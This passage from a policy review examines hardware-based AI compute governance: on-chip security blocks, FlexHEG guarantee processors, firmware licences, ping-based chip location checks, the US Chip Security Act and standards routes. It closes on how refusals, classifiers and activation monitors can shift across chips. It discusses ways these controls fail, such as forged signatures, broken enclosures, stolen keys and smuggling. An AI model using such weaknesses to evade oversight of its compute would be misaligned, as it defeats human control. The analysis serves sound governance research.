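of the chip. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against leaks through power use. But even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip. The harder engineering problem is fitting them into a layout where signals have very little time to spare. Auditors would also need to confirm that every path through the chip passes through several blocks, or an attacker could write programs that avoid them.

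The main weakness is that all the blocks could share a flaw. Someone who found a way to forge signatures could unlock the whole chip, and the maker couldn't replace a public key built into the circuit. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. In that version, the block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each challenge requires 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of an answer would then take about $2^{25}$ attempts, or a year at one per second.

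That estimate looks too optimistic. Suppose the block issues a new random challenge after each wrong answer. The attacker knows half the bits and guesses half of the others correctly, so each bit is right with a probability of 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{50} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800{,}000}$$

which means about three weeks of attempts rather than a year. Storing ten times as many secret bits would solve the problem, and memory for them is cheap.

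### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different arrangement, called FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. An AI chip and its memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second, much smaller "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and sign statements about it, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run when it reaches a limit.

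How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise it protects. If a company only has to prove what it did in the past, a seal that shows signs of tampering is enough, because inspectors can disregard statements from a chip with a broken seal. A promise about future use needs a stronger enclosure, since the owner could openly break the seal and keep using the chip. The enclosure might contain a wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. A sensor would detect the change and permanently disable the chip.

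#### Counting across many chips

Adding up meter readings from separate chips can count the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its result, labelled with the total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

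Their solution is a log with a separate entry for each chip, which travels with the data. When chip A receives chip B's log, it keeps the larger of the two values for each chip $s$:

$$L_A(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_A(s),\, L_B(s)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{total} = \sum_s L_A(s)$$

Chip A's log then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes the chips already exchange. The method would work in a mixed fleet if all the chipmakers used the same log format and counted operations the same way.

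A developer might try to pass off the results of an earlier run as new training data. The guarantee processor would therefore delay the use of outside data unless an auditor vouched for it. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching $10^{27}$ operations through successive runs would take at least 30 months.

#### Cost and physical security

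Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally accept an extra cost of 1–2%, or 5% if regulation required it. They also give rough figures for the computing power that encryption would use, although Ansari calls the effect on performance an open question that the literature hasn't addressed. Encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power, NVLink traffic about 3% and memory traffic about 11%. The memory figure is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure, where it wouldn't need encryption.

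The enclosure is the main weakness. It has to keep tools out while letting heat escape, and a chip can produce 1,200 watts. Technicians also couldn't open a sealed server to replace a failed chip. A maker could include spare chips, but this works better in Nvidia's racks, where chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip interrupts the routes between its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne expect that a nation state could probably break the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device.

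They also suggest modifying the network card, which another company could supply without waiting for the chipmaker. A prototype that monitors power use already exists, and they estimate that a working system would cost $10–100 million. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had made and tested either the FlexHEG processor or the security blocks.

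### Existing counters with new firmware

The cheapest option uses circuits that chips already have. An H100 contains counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. New firmware could stop the chip when one of these counters reached a licensed limit. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support licensing within a year, if they had secure boot, protection against returning to old firmware, and memory that owners can't easily change. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Intel already sells licences that unlock chip features, under the name Intel On Demand.

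This version doesn't need a random challenge if each licence has a number and the chip records the numbers it has used. The chip can store this record safely in tiny fuses that can't be reset, but it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences that last about 18 days to stay in service for five years.

Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined attacker, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. One signed firmware release with a security flaw could unlock every chip whose owner hadn't yet installed a later version. Tests by Pedersen and colleagues showed that the counters can also be inaccurate for individual training runs.

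| | Security blocks | Guarantee processor | Existing counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hardware | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | A small processor, an enclosure and encryption circuits | Little or none |
| Maturity | Design only | Partial prototype | Counters in use, licensing firmware proposed |
| Main weakness | A flaw shared by all the blocks | Physical attack on the enclosure | Tampering through firmware |

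Ansari favours using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. That seems sensible, though chipmakers would have to support two systems.

### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Meters and licences are part of a larger set of proposals that Ansari compared. The review covered literature on compute governance from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering research on hardware security. Ansari merged overlapping ideas into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each received one of four grades, though some have versions at more than one:

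| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A production system or working prototype exists | Physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip meters, off-switches, FlexHEG |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several states sign |

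Ansari then judged how well each mechanism suited domestic regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and self-regulation by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with what already exists, such as cloud companies' billing records. Treaties need evidence that rivals will believe, and most of it would come from some of the least mature mechanisms, including on-chip meters and off-switches. Physical inspection is the clearest exception, since it suits treaties well and could start now.

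Ansari relies on an earlier study by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks governments can impose such mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could end between 2032 and 2036. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work. AI tools may shorten the design stage, but data centres will still need years to replace their chips.

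The grades are one author's reading of published work, and no expert panel checked them. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and acknowledges that secret projects may be further ahead. The gap between what treaties need and what exists is probably real anyway, because the main evidence for it is the absence of working prototypes.

### What makers would have to agree on

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, four include on-chip checks and three include firmware licences. If every chipmaker designed its own version, a regulator would have to assess each one and run a separate licensing system for it. A common system would need agreement on five things, none of which seems to have a draft standard written for meters or licences.

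| What must be common | Nearest existing text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered chip | American export rule 3A090 | International agreement, and a way to treat special cases |
| Unit counted | Operations in EU and Californian law | A rule for number formats and for what counts as work |
| Licence message | Petrie's sample licence | A field for the unit, and a published format |
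| Key authority | Caliptra's double signature | A body that issues licences, and rules for refusing them |
| Conformance test | FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules | Tests for meters, licences and enclosures on AI chips |

The definition of a covered chip is the most advanced of the five. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from the export rule. They think its October 2023 revision covered the right chips, because buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. They recommend a fairly low threshold for registering chips, since a registry is cheap and makes it easier to add controls later. A higher threshold could determine which chips need a meter. Governments would have to renegotiate both thresholds as technology changed.

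Petrie's sample licence would be fairly easy to standardise. It contains a chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles and a signature. But a TPU and a GPU do different amounts of work per cycle, so a mixed fleet would need either a separate allowance for each type of chip or a unit based on operations.

Conformance tests are further away. FIPS 140-3 covers physical protection, but as of April 2025 only four products on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had its highest rating. These products protect cryptographic keys and produce far less heat than an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues found no applicable standard for tamper protection on AI chips. Testing the licence itself would be simpler. A laboratory could check that the chip rejects an old licence, a licence for another chip and one with an altered allowance, and that it blocks every type of operation when the allowance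 is zero.

Rival states would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every chip, which would run only if the two processors agreed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, but neither bloc could exploit a hidden function without the other's help. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or two enclosures, one inside the other.

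### Consumer GPUs, FPGAs and older chips

The fastest gaming GPUs are not much weaker than data-centre GPUs for AI and may offer better value, so a purely technical threshold could include them. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They doubt there are enough gaming GPUs to build a rival to frontier clusters, and think intelligence agencies would notice anyone who bought a large share of them. Governments could also put a small tax on chips with fast links or encourage chipmakers to restrict what software a chip can run, as games consoles do.

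Under the exemption, a malicious group could still adapt and run an existing model on a few gaming GPUs. Gomes points out that free tools already run compressed open-weight models on home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs from their analysis, so their conclusion that monitored chips can be kept under control doesn't apply to that hardware.

FPGAs are hard to meter because the work they do per clock cycle depends on the configuration. The meter would need a count of the multipliers each configuration file uses, and the licence check would have to be in the fixed part of the chip, because the owner can rewrite the rest. A workable rule might be that the chip loads only files that have a licence. Engineers who load new files many times a day would find this a nuisance. Petrie and Aarne see FPGAs as possible guarantee processors, since outsiders can inspect the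 configuration files.

Millions of older chips have no security blocks or guarantee processor. Some could receive licensing firmware, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Chips without secure boot would need a replacement network card or external measurements. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on makers' sales records, which should find most data-centre chips because a fairly small number of large companies own them.

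Old chips could remain a risk even as their share of the world's AI computing capacity shrinks. If that capacity keeps growing at the rate Emberson estimated, the chips in use today will make up less than 1% of it in four years. But they will be just as fast as they are now, and better training methods may let developers use them to train more dangerous models.

### Verification without exposing secrets

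The strongest argument for these mechanisms is that they could help rival states agree to limit their AI development, because each could check that the other was complying. An inspector with access to training code and model weights could check this but could also copy them. A guarantee processor could instead examine the work inside the enclosure and report only that the total was below the limit. Because its design would be open source, both sides could confirm that it didn't send anything else.

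Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model of when such an agreement would last. They find it stable if three conditions hold:

- Rapid detection limits a cheating state's chance of winning the race to 75%.
- Developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- Winning isn't worth more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power.

A simplified calculation shows why these numbers go together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, then cheating is worth

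$$0.75 \times 0.9 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$$

or almost exactly the same as complying. A government that valued victory at three times the present balance would expect to gain from cheating, and outsiders can't easily tell how a government values it.

Gomes also argues that checks in the chips could help poorer countries, many of which can't train large models and depend on downloading open-weight ones. The checks could allow these models to circulate while giving authorities some oversight of how people use them. This argument is more convincing for data centres than for the home computers and ordinary servers that many users of open models rely on, because those wouldn't have the checks.

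### The power to switch chips off

Like revocable certificates, licences would let outsiders shut down chips that a country had paid for, and many governments would see them as a tool of American power. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply first that guarantee processors can report on chips without controlling them, which gives states no new power to coerce. Reporting also needs only a seal that shows tampering, so it should be ready sooner. But with reporting alone, other countries would have to decide how to respond to a violation.

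Their other reply is to divide the authority among several states. Suppose $n$ states hold keys and a licence needs signatures from $k$ of them. Any $k$ states can keep the chips running, and any $n - k + 1$ can stop them by refusing to sign. With five states, $k = 5$ would let any one state shut down everyone's chips, while $k = 1$ would let a state that had broken the agreement keep licensing its own. Setting $k = 3$ is a compromise, but three allies could then switch off the other two states' chips. Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. It would offer little protection if it were too low, and the licence would restrict very little if it were too high.

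Security specialists worry instead that the keys would be an extremely valuable target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several countries, requiring several parties to use a key together and giving each batch of chips different keys. These precautions are standard for valuable keys, but they wouldn't help if a flaw in the licence circuit stopped legitimate work, possibly at hospitals or power companies.

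Critics also question whether the benefits justify the cost and the delay. Koopmanschap and Barten note that chips could be gathered under an agreement into monitored buildings, where the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. This works on existing chips of any make or age. But built-in licences would still apply to chips smuggled out of the building, and they could stop one customer's chips while the rest of the data centre kept working.

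## Chip location and the step from voluntary standard to law

Meters and licences are still proposals, but location checking, a simpler function, is close to becoming a legal duty in the United States. Some AI chips can already help establish their location, and Congress is about to vote on a bill that would make exporters check whether their chips have gone to China.

American officials know little about a chip after its first sale. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can detect when a chip passes through a third country, but provide no way to do so. Sales records don't help much either. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year to customers in Singapore, while shipments there came to less than 2%. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than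 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, since investigators know only about the schemes they have uncovered.

### How a delay check works

The main technical proposal is to time a chip's reply to a message. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark records the round-trip time $t$. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second ($c$), so the distance $d$ to the chip has an upper limit:

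$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. The real distance is usually much less. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Cables also take detours, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An inspector who wants certainty should still use 1,500 km, because a smuggler could use radio links, which are faster than fibre.

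Whether this is precise enough depends on the place. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply would show that the chip is somewhere else. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China, which many ordinary networks can't manage even within one city.

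A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore would add time, but a smuggler who copied the chip's private key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by the physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but to be useful here it would have to work on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

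Satellite positioning is much more precise than delay checks but easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes companies that already use delay checks, in the form of pings, to confirm which country holds their data.

A location check does not identify who is using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A data centre in Malaysia could rent all its GPUs to a Chinese company over the internet and still pass every location check.

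### Accuracy, cost and chip support

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the most thorough comparison of methods. They assessed five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise explains that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based delay checks met all four conditions. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some also weren't accurate or verifiable enough.

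The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. An inspector has to travel to every site, while an extra ping costs almost nothing once the software and servers exist. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in pings, and CSET's *Export controls* summarises the recommendation as a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

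Even a cheap location verification system can produce alerts that are expensive to investigate. Suppose exporters monitor a million chips, and one in a thousand fails to reply in time on a given day because of repairs or network faults. That would produce 1,000 false alerts a day. The Bureau of Industry and Security, whose resources Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes as "extremely constrained", couldn't investigate them all. Companies would have to resolve most alerts themselves before reporting anything.

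The delay check needs a chip that can prove its identity remotely, as Nvidia's recent GPUs can. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions a demonstration on H100s. Other makers would have to provide their own signing software, and many older accelerators have no protected key to sign with. A security chip on the server's circuit board could sign instead, but that would show only the board's location, and a smuggler could remove the accelerators and leave the board behind.

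### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act began as a bill about location and has gradually become one about diversion. The original was the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and a softer version followed as an amendment that August (U.S. House, 2025). A House committee passed a version in March 2026 by a vote of 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further version in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026).

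| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips must have |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that "permits location verification" |
| March 2026 | One year | A mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable |
| June 2026 | One year | The same, as far as the Commerce Department's own recommendations support it |

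The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. It gives three examples:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements by an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server

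The Commerce Department may also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination. The law would require an outcome without naming a technical standard, even though the official title of the 2025 U.S. House bill directed the department to "issue standards".

These options would suit a mixed fleet. Google could send TPUs to its own data centre abroad and sign a statement that it still controlled them, instead of programming them to answer pings. A reseller of Nvidia's GPUs might have to use pings. The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could be stricter where smuggling is common.

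The exemptions are broad. The bill covers data-centre products above the export-control thresholds, but not gaming GPUs, CPUs or network switches, and not any chip inside the United States. An FPGA would presumably be covered only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The U.S. House text also can't be read as requiring a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip outside a permitted area) or a location check that needs new hardware. A company that only manufactures other companies' designs has no duty under the bill. The department can waive the requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress if, among other conditions, they would burden American competitiveness too heavily.

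Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two practical criticisms. Audits need only be "periodic", not random or at short notice, so a dishonest company could move incriminating equipment off-site before inspectors arrived. Stronger mechanisms could also take about four years, because the department has two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, if it chooses to require them at all.

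The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of the others would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the defence bill includes language from the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. However, the negotiators may have changed some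 of the June details.

### The responses of chipmakers and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both statements from MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledges that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

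Both could be right, because Nvidia can probably ping its own recent GPUs, while the association also represents companies whose chips may lack the necessary security functions. The demonstration on H100s makes it hard to call the method "infeasible" for Nvidia's products. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because a demonstration with cooperative users doesn't show how well the method works against smugglers.

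Nvidia's public position has changed a lot. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips. That December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built an optional software update for customers that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia later released a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly and described diversion as "a drop in the bucket", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

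Huang, back at Nvidia after a brief absence, testified before a Senate committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he conceded that smuggling was happening but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. But the tool is optional, so smugglers can choose not to install it.

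The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location functions would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on the chips. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text doesn't fully support this claim, because it allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every covered chip it can trace abroad, with the chip's location and current user. Rehman would make that record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty.

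China objects to the idea of American chips that report to someone abroad. Its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking functions. A delay check doesn't let anyone control a chip, but Chinese officials can't easily confirm that the software does nothing else. Although the check isn't aimed at chips that Nvidia sells to China legally, a law requiring it would give Chinese officials another reason to prefer domestic chips.

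*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that permission to buy Nvidia's H200 doesn't seem to have changed China's plan to build its own AI hardware and software, so China may move away from American chips with or without tracking. Buyers in other countries are probably more sensitive to it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire. If customers switched to chips without location checks, the United States would lose both the sales and the location data.

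### Four ways to make a specification binding

The Chip Security Act creates a duty directly. Governments can also give legal or commercial force to a document that engineers have already written.

The European Union gives voluntary standards legal effect through harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write one, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to prove compliance some other way.

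The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards listed ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not hardware. The AI Act does call for standards on documenting energy use, which might lead companies to record something about their chips. But a company could follow every standard on the Commission's list without identifying its accelerators or showing that a safeguard still works on a different accelerator. ETSI has a specification for AI computing platforms, but a technical specification doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

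Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer. Its main duties begin in December 2027, and it lists ASICs and FPGAs with security functions among the products that need stricter assessment. A harmonised standard under the Act could cover secure boot or protected keys. But the Act is about keeping attackers out, so it gives no basis for requiring a chip to report its location or use.

China's route is less formal. SESEC describes an "established pattern" in which voluntary national standards become conditions of market access in practice. Its current example is GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary standard that grades how well an organisation manages AI risks in six areas. Chinese officials have announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and defence. SESEC expects European companies with large Chinese customers to be asked for such assessments soon.

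The Chinese hardware standards could become binding in the same way. A state-owned data centre might require the shared operator interface in its tenders. Nvidia and AMD, which didn't help to draft the interface, would then have to conform to it or lose the contract, even though no law required them to.

Public procurement also works this way for cryptography. American agencies that use it to protect sensitive data generally have to use modules tested under FIPS 140, so companies that want federal customers pay for the tests. The government could ask for signed identities or common usage logs when it buys AI chips, and it buys enough of them to influence suppliers. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* notes that the Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer will use 100,000 Nvidia chips. The article also argues that a government so dependent on one company is badly placed to police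 it. A buyer with no alternative supplier can't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, which gives governments a reason to support interoperable chips. The defence bill in the U.S. House (2026) includes a study of the Defense Department's semiconductor requirements, which would be one place to consider such purchasing conditions.

Export licences are the quickest route, because officials can attach a condition without a new law or a finished standard. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* describes a form of US authorisation that required applicants to be able to show that chips hadn't left the intended country, and that named delay checks as a possible method. The hope was that better market access would make chipmakers compete on security. But the authorisation was part of a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would withdraw. A company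 that had paid for location checks in order to qualify would have lost much of the benefit within months.

Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that licence conditions also need staff to enforce them. Officials may prefer other conditions, as in 2025, when the administration asked for 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales to China and 25% from H200 sales.

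### Committees, patents and listed companies

All these routes except the licence usually depend on a written standard, and standards committees are slow. IEEE's project on low-precision number formats began in February 2023 and still has no approved standard. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year to write its final rule. A committee that started work when the act became law would probably miss that deadline by a year or more.

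Chipmakers also do much of the drafting. Inspur, Enflame, Biren and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led work on several of the drafts at the Chinese hardware workshop in April 2026, according to SESEC. Employees of Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia wrote the proposed format for joint attestation. Outsiders would struggle to replace them, because few other people know what the chips can do. But a maker has little reason to propose a test that its products would fail, or a report that could drive customers away. Regulators could send their own engineers to the meetings, and would need to keep sending them for years.

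Patents become a bigger problem when a standard becomes compulsory. ISO, IEC and ITU ask companies with patents on a standard to license them free or on reasonable terms, but the parties often have to negotiate or go to court over what is "reasonable". Suppose ten companies each asked for 0.5% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so that its maker owed $1,500 per chip. The maker could leave the function out if the standard were voluntary, but would have to pay, sue or stop selling if the law required it. A government can reduce this risk by choosing a design whose contributors have already granted patent licences, as they do under open-source licences such as Caliptra's.

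American export rules make it harder to draft standards with Chinese companies. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and American companies have since needed a licence to send it technology that the export rules cover. Some American engineers became reluctant to speak at standards meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department responded in 2020 by allowing companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended this permission to other listed organisations. The permission covers lightly controlled technology and some encryption, but not the design of advanced AI chips. The export rules do not apply to published information.

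An Nvidia engineer could therefore discuss the format of a signed location report with Huawei, but not the unpublished circuits that protect the signing key. The two companies could agree on messages this way, but to agree on how well a chip must resist tampering, each would have to explain its own defences.

The problem extends beyond Huawei. The United States added Inspur and Biren to the list in 2023 and the Beijing Academy in 2025, so at least three of the organisations that led drafts at the April workshop have been on it. American companies could avoid all risk by staying away from committees with listed members, but that would leave more of the drafting to Chinese competitors. Those competitors are organising. At a meeting in Beijing on 8 April 2026, Huawei reported on progress in the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, and Alibaba reported on work in the IETF. SESEC says the participants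 concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets.

### Should the law name a standard?

An outcome-based law has advantages for mixed hardware. Exporters can use pings for recent GPUs and audits for chips that can't sign a message or have no internet connection. Engineers can replace a method when someone breaks it, without asking Congress to amend the law. O'Gara and colleagues also want hardware mechanisms to be adaptable, because developers use different chips and networks. Congress also couldn't name a location standard in the law yet, because no committee has written one.

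The main drawback is vagueness. Shao (2026), a law-journal note on the bill, criticises its ambiguous language and weak enforcement, and argues that it could miss its security goals while harming the American chip industry. The June text addresses part of this criticism by making violations punishable under the main export-control law, but it sets no numerical threshold for "significant confidence". The department might therefore accept both a daily check of a signed reply from every chip and an annual letter from a company saying that all its chips are present. CSET's researchers would also let companies choose their method at first, but only from methods that meet their four conditions, and a company's own letter would have trouble meeting the security condition.

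The department could set a measurable target instead. It might require a 95% chance of noticing each month if 5% of a site's chips had disappeared. An inspector who picked $n$ chips at random from the sales records and asked to see them would miss all the missing ones with a probability of about $0.95^n$. The sample would therefore have to satisfy

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95$$

which takes 59 chips, whether the site has 5,000 or 50,000. A ping system could meet the same target by contacting every chip. The company could choose whichever was cheaper, and the regulator could compare the two. A target like this would also rule out the annual letter.

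Some details, such as the format of location replies, need a common standard. Without one, a regulator that wanted to run its own landmark servers would need different software for every brand of chip. The department could publish one message format and presume that makers who used it had met that part of the rule, as the EU does with harmonised standards. Makers with a better method could still try to prove that it worked.

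Foster's next proposal would depend much more on a named standard. He plans a bill next year that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. The chip and the licensing authority would have to exchange messages that both can read, so audits and company letters couldn't replace a standard. Congress would also have to drop or rewrite the clause against kill switches if its final version resembles the one from June.

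## Whether safety tests and safeguards carry over to another chip

A model can behave differently on some of a company's chips even if the company knows where all of them are. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and aims for the same quality on all three, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Many people also run 4-bit copies of models that the developers tested at 16 bits. In both cases, a safety test on one system is useful for another only if the model and its safeguards behave in nearly the same way on both.

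### What each safeguard depends on

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What another chip could change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | The whole stack, including the code that picks each word and the program that grades the answers | The answers, and sometimes the grading |
| Trained refusals | The weights, and the arithmetic behind the first few words of a reply | Whether the model begins to refuse or to comply |
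| Separate classifiers | The classifier's own weights, stack and threshold | Verdicts on inputs that score close to the threshold |
| Monitors of internal activity | The values at particular layers, and a compiler that keeps them available | The readings, even if the answers stay the same |

A classifier that reads a text and gives it one score should be the least sensitive to rounding. If it blocks everything above 0.5 and another chip shifts its scores by 0.001, only texts that score within 0.001 of the threshold are classified differently. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first loses this advantage, because small errors can grow as it writes.

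### From a rounding error to a different answer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But the order of additions slightly affects the logits, and it can change with the chip, the kernel or the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

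If only two tokens are plausible, the probability of the first depends on the gap between their logits, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why rounding matters only when tokens have similar probabilities. Changing the gap by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 points.

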